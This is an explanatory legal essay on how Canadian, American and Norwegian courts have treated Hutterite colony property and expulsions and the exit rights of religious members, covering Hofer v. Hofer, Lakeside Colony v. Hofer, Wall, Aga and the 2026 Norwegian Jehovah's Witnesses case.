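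That answer dismisses one of the Amish claims too quickly. The Amish had said that learning together in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development, and that the fines would close their schools. Judges must accept such factual claims as true at that stage of a lawsuit, and losing a school would disturb an Amish upbringing far more than a picture book would. A better reason for the distinction, which the court did not spell out, is that in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* obeying the rule threatened the child's faith. An Amish child who has had a measles vaccine can still learn everything the parents believe, and it is the refusal to comply that threatens the schools. If the penalty for disobedience counted as interference with a child's religious development, a church school could challenge a fire code in the same way.

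Another difference is the danger to other people. Nearly all the children in these schools were unvaccinated, and diseases such as measles and whooping cough had recently spread in some Amish communities. New York could have cited this danger to defend its law even under strict scrutiny, but the court did not decide whether the law would survive that test.

Under Sotomayor's reading of *Yoder*, the Amish would have had a better argument than the Maryland parents, because mandatory vaccination makes the Amish do something their religion forbids. Under the majority's reading, *Yoder* protects a child's religious development, so it now covers families who object to a storybook but not the Amish objection to vaccination.

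## Hofer v. Hofer (1970): expelled Hutterites and the colony's property

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two years before the Amish fathers won *Yoder*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Hutterites who had taken up another faith and been expelled from their colony had no right to any of its property. They had asked for an equal share of the farm where they had lived and worked. But they had agreed in writing that a member who left would take no property, and most of the judges saw no reason to release them. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented because he thought the rule made it almost impossible for a Hutterite to change religion.

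### The dispute at Interlake Colony

Interlake Colony was a prosperous Hutterite farming community in Manitoba. Some of its members became followers of the Radio Church of God, which the American preacher Herbert W. Armstrong had built up through broadcasts and free magazines. Their new religion was hard to practise on the colony because Armstrong's followers kept Saturday as the Sabbath and did not hold their property in common. The Hutterian Brethren Church expelled the converts, and then the colony did too.

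The converts sued the members who had remained Hutterites. A federal judge later summarised the case in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1973), a dispute about Hutterites' income tax. The converts asked the court to declare that they still belonged to the Hutterian Brethren Church, wind up the colony, appoint a receiver to collect its assets, and divide everything equally among the seven parties on both sides. All seven had signed the colony's Articles of Association when it was formed.

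The claim, if successful, would have closed the colony and forced the members who were still Hutterites to start again with their own shares. That went far beyond a request for a leaving payment. The trial judge dismissed the action, and both the Manitoba Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

### What the members had signed

Many of Interlake's Articles were almost identical to those of Mixburn, a colony in Alberta. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the appeal in the same tax dispute, reprints the Mixburn terms at length.

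Members give the colony everything they own when they join, and anything they later inherit or earn also belongs to it. They work "without compensation or reward of any kind", but the colony feeds, clothes and houses them, pays for doctors and dentists, looks after them in illness and old age, and educates their children. It holds its property for the common benefit of the members "so long as they remain members". Members who leave or are expelled take nothing with them, even if they brought in land or money. Their heirs and creditors cannot claim anything either.

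The terms also cover members' spouses and children who have not joined. The colony supports them as long as they obey its rules, and they too must give it all their labour without pay. Someone who grows up on a colony may therefore have worked for it for years before accepting baptism.

A Hutterite who left under these terms had very little to fall back on. According to the evidence in the tax case, members had no savings, insurance, houses, vehicles or tools of their own, and received no government pensions or children's allowances. Esau points out that the losers in an ordinary church property dispute still have their own homes.

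### Ritchie: the colony as an arm of the church

Justice Roland Ritchie, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether the converts were still members. The Articles allowed expulsion, and only members of the Hutterian Brethren Church could belong to a colony, so people who had joined a different church no longer qualified. Canadian judges sometimes have to compare two versions of a creed to decide which faction has kept the faith. Esau counts *Hofer* among the easy cases, because the converts had plainly moved from one religion to another. He groups it with a 1920 Manitoba case in which a congregation of Icelandic Lutherans voted 38 to 16 to merge with Unitarians, who reject the Trinity. The courts gave the building to the minority that had opposed the merger.

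The converts' claim to the assets depended on whether the colony was a partnership. In a partnership each partner owns a share, and a court can wind up the business and pay the shares out, which was the remedy they wanted. Ritchie found it "impossible to view the Interlake Colony as any form of partnership". The farm made money, but no member was entitled to any of the profit. He called the colony "merely an arm of the church". Hutterites hold property in common as a religious duty, so for them the farm was part of their religious life, not a business.

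The court concluded from this description that the colony held its property for a religious purpose, for the people who shared that purpose. Church membership was a condition of living there and receiving support, so anyone who lost their membership lost both, even after a lifetime of work. The converts had promised the colony their labour in return for their keep, which they had received. On this reasoning, the colony owed them no wages, and they had no investment to withdraw.

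The Supreme Court had described colonies differently in 1939, when a Manitoba colony in debt wanted to use a federal law that helped farmers settle with their creditors. In *Barickman Hutterian Mutual Corporation v. Nault*, Chief Justice Lyman Duff held that the colony counted as a farmer, and called its corporation "simply the legal instrumentality" by which a community of farmers managed its affairs. Ritchie cited this decision with approval. The two descriptions do not contradict each other outright, since a monastery can also run a farm. Colonies benefited from being treated as farmers when they were in debt and as a church when former members claimed a share of their property.

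The two descriptions conflicted in the tax dispute. Justice Urie, the trial judge, held in 1973 that a colony's main purpose was farming for profit, and that each member owed tax on an equal share of the profit even though nobody received one. He reconciled this with *Hofer* by reasoning that members earned the money and then signed it away. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 1975. Relying on Ritchie, it held that members were never entitled to the profits, "either in individual shares or collectively", and owed tax only on the value of their keep.

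The difference matters to someone who leaves because courts sometimes relieve people of harsh forfeitures. Members who leave forfeit something only if they earned a share and signed it away, not if they never had one. The Court of Appeal's reading fits the documents better than Urie's. It is also fairer, because under Urie's reading a Hutterite could have paid tax for thirty years on a share of the profits and then left with none of it.

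### Cartwright: a contract between adults

Chief Justice John Cartwright, joined by Justice Wishart Spence, agreed with the result but not with all of Ritchie's reasons. In Urie's reading, Cartwright relied on the contract, reasoning that the converts had accepted the rule by signing the Articles, so the Court should not release them from it.

Cartwright's reasoning is narrower than Ritchie's, which would defeat a claim by almost anyone who left the church, whether or not they had signed anything. Under Cartwright's, a person who never signed might still have a claim, such as a nineteen-year-old who has worked on the farm without pay and leaves before baptism. That person would still need a legal basis for the claim, and the colony would answer that it had provided years of food, housing and schooling.

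The contract argument depends on the people who signed having had a fair chance to refuse. A Hutterite deciding whether to sign has usually lived on a colony since birth and owns nothing, so refusing would mean leaving with nothing, just as breaking the agreement later would. Still, the rule can hardly have surprised people who had helped found a colony on it.

### Pigeon: freedom to change religion

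Justice Pigeon took religious freedom to include the freedom to abandon a religion as well as to adopt one. In his view, a church may make rules for its members, but not rules that take this freedom away. He thought the Hutterite rule did so by making it nearly impossible to leave, since members who stopped believing had to give up their home, their livelihood and everything they used, including their clothes.

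The dispute was private and the Charter was twelve years away, so Pigeon could not strike the rule down as a violation of a constitutional right. His argument works best as a claim about which contracts a court should enforce. Judges refuse to enforce private agreements that offend public policy, and a promise never to change one's religion could well be one of them. If a court should not enforce that promise, it has reason to hesitate before enforcing a rule with nearly the same effect.

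The majority reasonably answered that the colony did not forbid anyone to change religion. It stopped supporting people who no longer shared its purpose, as a church stops paying a minister who has lost his faith. The comparison is sound for future support but less convincing for past work, because the minister has had a salary and could have saved some of it, while the Articles gave the colony everything a Hutterite earned.

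Even if Pigeon was right that the rule was too harsh, the converts were not necessarily entitled to equal shares. A court might have required the colony to give them enough to live on for a year or two and left the farm intact, but the converts had asked for the colony to be dissolved. That request made it easier to treat the case as a choice between the colony's survival and the converts' freedom.

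### Earlier American rulings on common property

The result was consistent with U.S. precedent. Between 1852 and 1914 the U.S. Supreme Court decided four disputes over the property of communal religious societies, and the communal side won each time.

The Separatists were poor German emigrants who founded the village of Zoar, Ohio. Their leader, Bimeler, bought the land in 1817 on credit and in his own name. In 1819 and 1824 the members signed constitutions that renounced individual property. One member, Johannes Goesele, died in 1827, and his heirs later asked for the land to be divided. In *Goesele v. Bimeler* (1852), the Court refused. Goesele had given up any claim to property in exchange for lifelong support, and the justices saw no forfeiture because he had done so by voluntary contract. The Court added that the arrangement did not tie up the land forever, since a majority of members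 could sell it and disband at any time. The Separatists did so in 1898.

A Hutterite colony is harder to dissolve than Zoar was. Mixburn's terms required the consent of three-quarters of the members. According to Esau, Lakeside Colony in Manitoba also needs the consent of its wider Hutterite group, and the church keeps whatever property is left. Unlike the people of Zoar, Lakeside's members cannot recover their land by acting together.

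The Harmony Society, which German immigrants founded in Pennsylvania in 1805, held all property in common and let its leaders decide whether to give a departing member anything. Joshua Nachtrieb left in 1846 with a donation of $200 and signed a receipt saying he had withdrawn of his own accord. He then sued for a share of the property. A lower court treated him as expelled and awarded him $3,890. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that award in *Baker v. Nachtrieb* (1856) and upheld the society's agreement with its members. Because Nachtrieb had signed the receipt, the justices did not have to decide what the society would have owed him if it had expelled him.

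By the time of *Schwartz v. Duss* (1902), the Harmony Society had shrunk to a handful of people, who planned to transfer its property to a corporation. Descendants of former members argued that the society had dissolved and that its assets should go to the heirs of those who had contributed them. The Court held that the society had not dissolved and that its agreements determined everyone's rights, so the remaining members kept control of the property.

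The fourth case concerned Augustine Wirth, a Benedictine monk who wrote books. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Order of St. Benedict v. Steinhauser* explains that because he had taken a vow of poverty, the money he earned belonged to his order. The order claimed his estate after he died, and in 1914 the Court unanimously awarded it to the order. The justices treated the dispute as a matter of civil rights, not canon law. They held that common ownership was not against public policy where members gave up private property "with freedom of withdrawal".

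These rulings support *Hofer* less than the results suggest. In three of the four cases, the person who had given up the property was dead, so nobody needed it to start a new life. In the fourth, Nachtrieb did need it, but he had accepted a payment. The court in the Benedictine case also assumed that members were free to withdraw, a freedom Pigeon thought Hutterites lacked. Most Hutterites have known only the colony, whereas a monk has normally grown up outside his order, with a family and an education of his own.

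An American court today might refuse to decide such a dispute before even considering the contract. The federal judge who declined to choose between the Hutterite factions in South Dakota thought that no court could settle a dispute between Hutterites and their colony over its assets without "extensive inquiry into religious doctrine and beliefs", according to Church Law & Tax (1995). The justices who awarded Wirth's estate had seen no such difficulty. If a court refuses to decide, the colony keeps the land, so the effect on the person leaving is much the same as losing in *Hofer*.

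### Kukathas, Kymlicka and Barry on the cost of leaving

Political philosophers have used *Hofer* to argue about how much a liberal state may require of illiberal groups. Chandran Kukathas's theory supports the colony. "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) argues that a cultural community has authority over its members because they accept it, and that the basic right it must respect is their right to leave. That right is meaningful only if a wider society is willing to take them in, as Manitoba's was. The community does not have to fund their departure. In later work, including *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argues that a person can be free to leave even when the cost of leaving is very high.

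Kukathas's view also protects people's ability to commit themselves to sharing everything for life, which Pigeon's view puts at risk. If the state insists that any member can later withdraw an equal share, the others can't rely on that commitment. The colony then starts to resemble an investment fund, and this kind of religious life becomes harder to live.

But in this theory, the right to leave is the members' main protection against everything else the group may do to them. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy' in the Political Theory of Cultural Diversity* (2006) disputes the wider reliance on exit in theories of this kind. The Hutterite rule illustrates the difficulty, because a member who disagrees with the elders about anything has to weigh the disagreement against the loss of a home. The rule therefore also affects how freely people can speak while they stay.

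Will Kymlicka sides with Pigeon in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He distinguishes the protections a minority seeks against the larger society from the restrictions it places on its own members. He supports many protections, such as those that stop outsiders from buying up a minority's land, but objects to restrictions that keep members from questioning and revising their beliefs. The Hutterites' property rule is such a restriction because it penalises a member who rejects the colony's religion. Kymlicka does not conclude that the state should always intervene, and he gives some weight to the promises governments made to groups like the Hutterites when seeking them as settlers.

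Brian Barry argues in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that the state should make sure people have a real option to leave, which means that they must not lose too much by leaving. He sorts these losses by their source. The state can do nothing for a Catholic who loses the sacraments by leaving the church. It should not force former friends to keep seeing someone who has left, because they are free to choose their company. But it can stop an employer from dismissing a worker for changing religion, and Barry thinks it should.

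The loss of a colony's support is hard to place in this scheme. Like the loss of friends, it results from an association that people are entitled to form. But contract and trust law determine how much the leaver loses, and a legislature could change that without forcing anyone to live or worship with anyone else, so the loss is closer to losing a job than to losing a friend. Barry's concern with excessive cost also suggests a different remedy from the one the converts wanted. It would depend on how much a person needs to begin again, which has little to do with the value of the colony's land.

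### A colony worth $10 million

Suppose a colony has 100 members and property worth $10 million, or $100,000 per member. The property's value changes only through payments to members who leave. A member who leaves receives nothing under the *Hofer* rule, an equal share under a pro rata rule, and a fixed grant of $25,000 under a third rule. The table shows the value of the property that remains in the colony, with the amount per remaining member in brackets.

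| Members who have left | No share | Pro rata share | $25,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million ($111,000) | $9 million ($100,000) | $9.75 million ($108,000) |
| 50 | $10 million ($200,000) | $5 million ($100,000) | $8.75 million ($175,000) |
| 90 | $10 million ($1 million) | $1 million ($100,000) | $7.75 million ($775,000) |

Because departing members get no share, the colony keeps all its property however many leave, although it may run out of people to work it. Someone who leaves after forty years has nothing. Each departure also increases the amount of property per remaining member. If 51 members expelled the other 49, that amount would rise from $100,000 to about $196,000. Hutterites can't spend that money on themselves, which weakens the temptation to expel others, but the majority would still control much more property per person. The Supreme Court of Canada's later ruling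 in *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992) requires a fair procedure before an expulsion but does not remove this gain.

The pro rata rule can hurt those who stay, even though the table shows them always having $100,000 each, because a colony's wealth is mostly land, buildings and machinery. A colony that clears $300,000 a year after feeding everyone can pay three departing members a year out of income, but it has to borrow or sell property to pay any more. Suppose a hurried sale brings in only 80 per cent of what the property is worth, so that the colony must give up $125,000 of property to pay out $100,000. If many members leave at once, the first eighty use up the $10 million and the last twenty get nothing. Anyone who suspected that others were about to leave would have a strong reason to leave first, just as depositors who doubt a bank have a reason to withdraw their money before others do.

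Equal shares are not obviously fair either. A member baptised last year would receive as much as one who had worked for forty years. Some of the property may also have come from other colonies. Longhofer describes how several colonies rescued Lakeside from financial ruin in 1979 with labour, cash and equipment, which they presumably did not intend as a gift to people who would later leave the church. The effect of equal shares also depends on the colony's size. One person leaving a colony of 100 would take one per cent of its property, but the converts at Interlake wanted a seventh for each of seven people.

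A fixed grant avoids most of these problems. The same $300,000 of income would pay for twelve departures a year, and those who left would have something to live on while they looked for work. A majority that expelled 49 people would owe them $1,225,000, so it would still gain, but less. The grant would need an upper limit for poor colonies. If the property were worth only $1 million, $25,000 would be two and a half times an equal share, and members would again have a reason to hurry out. The grant would also do little for a sixty-year-old who leaves with no pension.

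Hutterites sometimes divide their property. When a colony grows too large, at roughly a hundred people, some members form a new one, and the old colony gives them money and materials. After the schism of the 1990s, the leaders of the two factions agreed to divide the disputed colonies' assets pro rata to end the lawsuits. In both cases, the people who received a share remained Hutterites and continued to hold it in common. A leaving grant, by contrast, would make a colony pay for a life it believes is wrong. Some colonies already give departing members a gift, so the payment itself need not offend their beliefs, but a law requiring it would take that decision away from the colonies.

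## Lakeside Colony v. Hofer (1992): fair procedure before expulsion

Daniel Hofer Sr., a Hutterite at Lakeside Colony in Manitoba, quarrelled with the other members over a hog feeder. They considered him expelled and asked the courts to remove him and six others from the colony's land. Hofer insisted that he had left neither his church nor his faith, unlike the people who lost *Hofer v. Hofer* in 1970, who had plainly joined another church. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to remove the seven because the colony had not given them proper notice before deciding to expel them. The colony then gave notice, expelled them again and won in a Manitoba court in 1994.

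### A quarrel over a hog feeder

Hofer said he had invented the feeder's mechanism, but another colony had patented a similar one, and the patent's new owner moved to enforce it. Mackey (1990) reports in *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* that Hofer accused the leaders of nearby Crystal Spring Colony of stealing his design to make up for losses on their farm. Lakeside asked him to stop making the feeders, and he refused.

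According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), the colony's voting members took up the matter at a general meeting. When Hofer would not stop speaking, the chair asked him to leave and proposed that he eat and worship apart from the others. All Hutterite punishments are forms of exclusion like this. Hutterites speak of "offering" the punishment, which the offender should accept as the way back into the community. In their view, someone who rejects it has expelled himself. Hofer rejected it, and the others told him that he no longer belonged to the church. The members took no formal vote. They met again ten days later to see whether he would repent and ask to return, but Hofer, who knew about the meeting, did not attend.

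Hofer had asked for a "higher court" of the church to hear him, and ministers reluctantly agreed after a long delay. Before the hearing, the colony's lawyers wrote to Hofer and two others to say they were no longer members and had to leave. They stayed, and the colony sued. When the ministers finally met, Hofer and his supporters refused to attend, and the ministers extended the shunning to all contact.

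Three of the other defendants were Hofer's adult sons, baptised members who had sided with their father. The colony maintained that their support for him had automatically ended their membership. The remaining three were young men who had not yet been baptised and whose parents were still members in good standing.

The lawsuit surprised outsiders because Hutterites traditionally avoid the courts. John Redekop, a political scientist and a director of the Mennonite Central Committee, told Mackey that the committee could have mediated, and that he saw "an atypical preoccupation with material gain". John Badertscher, who headed religious studies at the University of Winnipeg, thought the colony had little choice. Badertscher had a point, since the colony's pacifism ruled out removing anyone by force, and shunning works poorly on a group of seven who can still talk to each other.

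The trial judge, Patrick Ferg, ruled for the colony in October 1989 and ordered the group to leave. They won permission to stay until their appeal, though they had to keep out of several buildings, including the dining hall. The Manitoba Court of Appeal upheld Ferg's ruling in January 1991, with one judge dissenting.

### Why the Court agreed to decide

Justice Charles Gonthier, writing for six of the seven judges, first held that a court should hear the dispute because the colony's property rights depended on whether Hofer was still a member. An owner can normally have strangers removed from its land, but Lakeside's Articles of Association gave members a right to live on the colony and receive its support. A judge therefore had to decide Hofer's membership before treating him as a trespasser.

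The dispute was about property for the colony and about a contract for Hofer, but Gonthier did not think this difference mattered much. He quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who had treated a contractual right to earn a living like a property right and contrasted it with the right to enter a social club, which a court would not enforce. Membership in a Hutterite colony plainly belonged with the right to earn a living.

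Gonthier also observed that the defendants wanted the Court only to refrain from helping to enforce the expulsion. This makes his ruling easier to defend against the charge of interfering in a church. The colony had asked the state to evict people, and a court has good reason to check how an expulsion was decided before sending officers to enforce it.

He would review how the colony had expelled Hofer but not whether the expulsion was justified. The colony accepted that a court could check whether it had followed its own rules and acted fairly.

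### Which rules bound the colony

Lakeside had four sources of rules. A federal statute of 1951 incorporated the Hutterian Brethren Church under a board of nine managers. A constitution signed by representatives of sixty colonies in 1950 divided authority among the whole church, its three branches and the individual colonies. Lakeside also had its own Articles and followed the mostly unwritten customs of Hutterites everywhere.

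The defendants argued that the statute gave the nine managers control of all church discipline, so nobody else could expel them. Gonthier called this absurd, since nine people could not supervise discipline in hundreds of colonies and had never tried. He concluded that the statute had created a corporation separate from the church to deal with outside threats to all Hutterites. The distinction is strained, because the two shared a name and the same managers ran both at the same meetings. But it let the Hutterites keep their ordinary system of discipline despite a badly drafted statute.

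The constitution prevailed over the Articles if the two conflicted. The force of custom was less clear. The Senior Elder of the church testified that Hutterites live by unwritten practices dating from the church's origins, and Gonthier accepted that they probably regard custom as their highest authority. He also recognised that judges could misunderstand it, quoting a law professor's warning about a "Dismal Swamp of obscure rules and doctrines". But he reasoned that once a court has taken a case, it must understand the rules as well as it can. He therefore held that a well-established custom can bind members as an unwritten term of their agreement. On that basis he upheld the Senior Elder's practice of letting a small group of ministers settle disputes, which the constitution did not expressly forbid.

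However, Gonthier would not let custom replace a decision by the colony. The Articles allowed expulsion by majority vote for certain causes, such as disobedience. Even if Hutterites believe that offenders expel themselves, he wrote, somebody still has to decide whether a particular person has done so. The law normally requires a vote unless the rules clearly make expulsion automatic. An Alberta judge had reached a similar conclusion about a Hutterite colony in 1921. An unambiguous consensus at a meeting could count as a vote, though.

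### The defective notice

The colony lost because it had not given the defendants proper notice before deciding to expel them. Gonthier held that a colony must tell members why they might be expelled, not only that it will discuss their conduct at a meeting. Hofer had no proper notice before the first meeting, and the second meeting could not correct this because the members had called it on the assumption that he was already expelled. His sons received no notice, and nobody had warned the three young men that they might have to leave unless they changed their ways.

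A proper hearing might not have changed the result, but Gonthier held that the law requires one "no matter how obvious the decision to be made may be". Hofer and his sons had therefore been members all along, and the three young men could stay.

Because the defendants won, they were still members and could live at Lakeside. But they had been accumulating property of their own, and under the Articles everything a member acquires belongs to the colony, so the colony might still be entitled to that property. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket, *Daniel Hofer, Sr., et al. v. Michael Wollmann, et al*, confirms that the judges left the colony free to bring such a claim.

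### McLachlin's dissent

Justice Beverley McLachlin would have ruled for the colony. She argued that notice exists so that people can prepare a defence, and that a court need not insist on it when they already know what is at stake and have had their say. In her view, the defendants had freely chosen to expel themselves, knowing the consequences, so the colony had no decision to make and nothing to give notice of. Even if it had made a decision, they knew in advance what it would be about and had every opportunity to respond.

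Her argument is strongest for Hofer himself, who spoke at the first meeting and must have known the customs as well as anyone there. It is much weaker for the three young men. If a community could describe every expulsion as the member's own choice, it would never have to give anyone a hearing.

A Hutterite disciplinary meeting is supposed to bring about repentance. The majority's rule makes it more like a trial, because the colony must formally warn a man that he may lose his home, and this may make reconciliation harder. At Lakeside, letters from the colony's lawyers had probably already had that effect.

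### What the victory was worth

After the ruling, according to Esau, the colony gave proper notice and expelled the members again. In 1994 a Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions. It also held that, under the rule in *Hofer v. Hofer*, the members had no claim to a share of the assets, although they had lived on the colony all their lives.

The right to fair procedure had mainly given Hofer's group more time at Lakeside. The quarrel began in about 1987, so the litigation had kept them there for roughly seven years. That time is valuable to people who have to find new homes and work, but Gonthier's ruling did not require the colony to help them do either.

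A hearing is more likely to change the outcome when the facts are in dispute or the people deciding have not made up their minds. At Lakeside, everyone knew that Hofer had defied the colony, and the members who judged him the second time had already rejected him once. The defendants had raised bias, but Gonthier found it unnecessary to discuss. The colony's members eat, work and worship together, so it is hard to see which of them could have been unbiased. Ministers from other colonies might have been, but some of them had already ordered the complete shunning.

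The 1994 result also shows that the no-share rule applies even to people who keep their religion. Justice Pigeon had objected in *Hofer* that the rule stopped Hutterites from leaving their faith. The Lakeside defendants wanted to keep theirs, and a rival Hutterite faction later accepted them. They made no counterclaim for part of the assets because they believed it was wrong to bring lawsuits, so the judge did not have to consider dividing the property between two groups of Hutterites.

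### The schism and the American refusals

The rival faction came out of a split among the Schmiedeleut, the branch of the church that included all of Manitoba's colonies. After the 1992 ruling, its members quarrelled over whether a church meeting had voted their Senior Elder out of office. They also disagreed about his alliance with the Bruderhof, a communal Christian group in the eastern United States, about financial dealings, and about whether Hutterite leaders had broken the tradition against going to court. Manitoba's roughly one hundred colonies divided almost evenly. In 1993 the highest body of the Hutterite church adopted a new constitution and recognised the elder's opponents as the true Schmiedeleut, but his supporters said the body had acted irregularly.

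Some colonies also split, and in most of the resulting lawsuits a minority loyal to the elder tried to take control of the property. *The Courts and the Colonies* (Esau 2004) follows about a dozen cases in the two countries. The main litigation in Manitoba ended when the factions agreed to divide the disputed assets, before a judge had to choose between them. Esau doubts that any court would have given half the province's colonies to the other half.

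Judges refused to decide two South Dakota cases, *Wollman v. Poinsett Hutterian Brethren* (1994) in federal court and *Decker v. Tschetter Hutterian Brethren* (1999) in the state supreme court. In both, a minority who supported the elder claimed that the majority had left the true church by disobeying him.

American courts normally have two ways of deciding a church property dispute without ruling on doctrine. One is to defer to the church. *Watson v. Jones* (1871) arose when a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville split over slavery. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must accept the ruling of the highest authority in a hierarchical church. In a congregational church, they usually accept the majority's vote. Under this approach, a court does not ask whether the church was fair or even whether it obeyed its own law. In a later case, the Court let the Serbian Orthodox Church remove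 a bishop even though state courts had found that it broke its own rules. Justice William Rehnquist objected that judges should not become "handmaidens of arbitrary lawlessness".

The other way, which the Court approved in *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), is to apply neutral principles of property law. A judge reads the deeds, bylaws and church constitution as secular documents and disregards questions of doctrine. In *Tschetter*, Justice Gilbertson thought this impossible because religious ideas ran through all the Hutterite documents, and a colony has "no separate secular life". Deferring to the church could not help the plaintiffs either, because their whole case was that its decisions were wrong. The courts therefore abstained and left the dispute unresolved.

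Abstention favours whoever already has possession. In South Dakota that was the majority on each colony, but at Lakeside it would have been Hofer, because the colony needed a court order to remove him. An American court may, however, decline to review an expulsion and still enforce it. In 1979 a Louisiana appeals court refused to examine how a Baptist church had expelled some of its members but approved an injunction keeping them off the church's property. If a court did the same for a Hutterite colony, the state could evict people from their homes without anyone checking whether they had received a hearing.

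### Wall and Aga: no hearing without a legal right

*Lakeside* left some doubt about how much an expelled member had to lose before a Canadian court would intervene. Gonthier had written that whether a right was labelled "property" or "contract" mattered less than whether it was "of sufficient importance to deserve the intervention of the court". Randy Wall, the Calgary realtor whose Jehovah's Witness congregation expelled him, took this to cover any sufficiently serious loss. Two Alberta courts let his case go ahead, and most of the appeal judges thought a breach of natural justice could be enough on its own for a court to intervene.

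The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that interpretation in 2018. Justice Rowe read Gonthier as referring only to legal rights. This fits the passage, in which Gonthier was comparing two kinds of legal right. Rowe added that judicial review, the procedure Wall had used, exists to check decisions by the state. A private group's decision does not become a state decision just because it affects many people.

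Rowe added that courts should not decide religious questions, including some questions of procedure, even when a legal right is at stake. The Witnesses' handbook refers to steps in the Gospel of Matthew that members should take before reporting serious wrongdoing to the elders. Judges have no authority to decide whether someone has followed them. Hutterite discipline involves very similar steps, in which one person confronts the offender, then a few do so together, and finally the whole community meets. Gonthier had been willing to treat such customs as binding rules. Rowe left room for this by allowing judges to review religious procedures that form part of a contract. A contract therefore gives a member access to court and lets the judge consider questions that would otherwise be off limits.

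The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which had intervened in *Wall*, welcomed the ruling in *Supreme Court of Canada upholds freedom of association* as confirmation that neither courts nor governments can make people associate unwillingly. An order for a fair hearing interferes less than the centre's statement suggests, because the group can hold the hearing and expel the member again, as Lakeside did. But Wall's congregation had no paid staff and no property. Even a modest duty of fairness would have required volunteer elders to run something like a tribunal and defend it in court.

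Wall's congregation also had no written rules. The Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Toronto had a constitution and a bylaw, but the five people expelled from it also lost. They had served on a committee that investigated a movement some members considered heretical. They complained when the archbishop did not act on the committee's findings, and he expelled them. Ontario's Court of Appeal thought their applications, their monthly contributions and the church's rules might form a contract. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in *Aga* (2021). Rowe wrote that if written rules always created a contract, courts could intervene in the affairs of every association that had them.

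The trial-level judge had found that the five did not know about the bylaw until the lawsuit, and the membership form did not mention it. That supports Rowe's conclusion, but the archbishop's letters had cited the bylaw as his authority for expelling them. The leaders could thus rely on the church's rules to expel members who could not ask a court to hold the leaders to those rules. Bhabha's *What Makes a Contract?* criticises the Court for relying on the parties' intention to create legal relations without examining the scholarly debate about that requirement.

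*Aga* did not overrule *Lakeside*. Justice Rowe treated the unfair expulsions in *Lakeside* as a breach of the colony's contract with its members. A colony could try to avoid review by declaring that its Articles have no legal force, but this would weaken its defence against members who claim a share of the property, because members give up that claim in the same Articles. The colony would then have to rely on Justice Ritchie's other argument in *Hofer*, that the colony holds its land for a religious purpose.

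### How far apart are Canada and the United States?

Esau argued in 2003 that Canadian and American courts are closer in practice than in theory. In theory, a Canadian judge can interpret a church's documents as they would a private club's, while the First Amendment bars American judges from deciding religious questions. But he found that American courts decide most church property disputes, either by deferring to church authorities or by applying neutral principles of law, and abstain only in some. Canadian judges seldom rule that a faction has abandoned its faith unless the departure is obvious. They often conclude that both sides still belong and evict neither, which has much the same effect as abstention. They also increasingly cite American cases.

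American courts can also do some checking even when they defer to religious bodies. In 1980 South Carolina's supreme court cancelled an expulsion by the board of a Baptist church because there was no evidence that the board, rather than the congregation, had the power to expel members. Gonthier had to answer a similar question when Hofer's side argued that only the nine managers could act.

Esau's argument is convincing for property disputes after a schism, but less so for expulsions. In a 1963 case, Iowa's supreme court let stand a Baptist church's expulsion of several deacons because a majority had voted for it, even though the church hadn't told them the charges or given them a hearing. Hofer won on a very similar complaint. Esau himself notes that Canadian courts impose natural justice on religious groups and that American courts applying pure deference do not.

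After *Wall* and *Aga*, believers who lose only their membership can expect little help from judges in Canada, as in the United States, but the reasons differ. Canadian courts refuse because the member has no legal right to enforce. Rowe listed statutes among the possible sources of such a right, so a legislature could create a right to a fair hearing, although the Charter would apply to that law. An American legislature that tried the same would have to overcome the First Amendment.

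The gap remains widest for Hutterites, who can lose their homes as well as their church. In Manitoba, a member can insist that the colony give him notice and a hearing before it gets a court's help to evict him. *Poinsett* and *Tschetter* suggest that a South Dakota judge would probably refuse to consider whether he had received either.

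## Norway v. Jehovah's Witnesses (2026): shunning and the freedom to leave

A Jehovah's Witness who leaves the church keeps the home and savings that a Hutterite would lose, but other Witnesses, even parents and grown children, are supposed to stop seeing that person. In 2022 the Norwegian government refused the Witnesses their public grant and cancelled their registration as a religious community, arguing that this shunning harmed children and deterred members from leaving. The Supreme Court of Norway ruled for the Witnesses on April 29, 2026. All five justices found too little evidence of harm to children, but they split three to two on whether shunning puts improper pressure on members to stay.

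### Grants, registration and section 6

Norway had a state church until 2012, but it has paid grants to other religious communities since 1969. The constitution now requires the state to support all religious and secular belief communities on an equal footing. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2026-1009-A* (2026), which ended the case, explains that a registered community can claim about as much per member as the Church of Norway receives. The Witnesses claimed for 12,727 members in 2021. They said the grants came to NOK 16–18 million a year, or roughly NOK 1,300 per member. Registration also lets a community perform legally valid weddings and gives stronger legal protection to what people confide in pastoral care.

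Section 6 of the Religious Communities Act of 2020 lets the state refuse or reduce a grant if a community uses violence, coercion or threats. The grounds also include conduct that would "violate children's rights" or "otherwise seriously violate the rights and freedoms of others", in the English translation of the Borgarting Court of Appeal's judgment (2025). Encouraging any of this conduct is also grounds, and the state may refuse or withdraw registration for the same reasons. The state must prove its case, and the parliamentary committee that considered the bill said the threshold should remain high.

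### How shunning works

People become Witnesses by baptism, and those raised in the faith usually choose to be baptised between the ages of fifteen and eighteen. A congregation can expel a baptised member who commits a serious sin, such as adultery, and does not repent. Witnesses treat members who resign the same way as those who are expelled.

The rules make two main exceptions for relatives. Those who live with the former member continue ordinary family life, but they no longer worship together. Those who live elsewhere may be in touch about "necessary family matters", such as illness, but should keep contact to a minimum. A Witness who keeps seeing an unrelated former member after repeated warnings may face a judicial committee, the panel of elders that can expel people. One who keeps seeing a relative may lose privileges in the congregation, but normally faces a committee only for persistent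 religious contact or for openly criticising the expulsion. A board member of the Norwegian Witnesses testified that he knew of nobody expelled for such contact.

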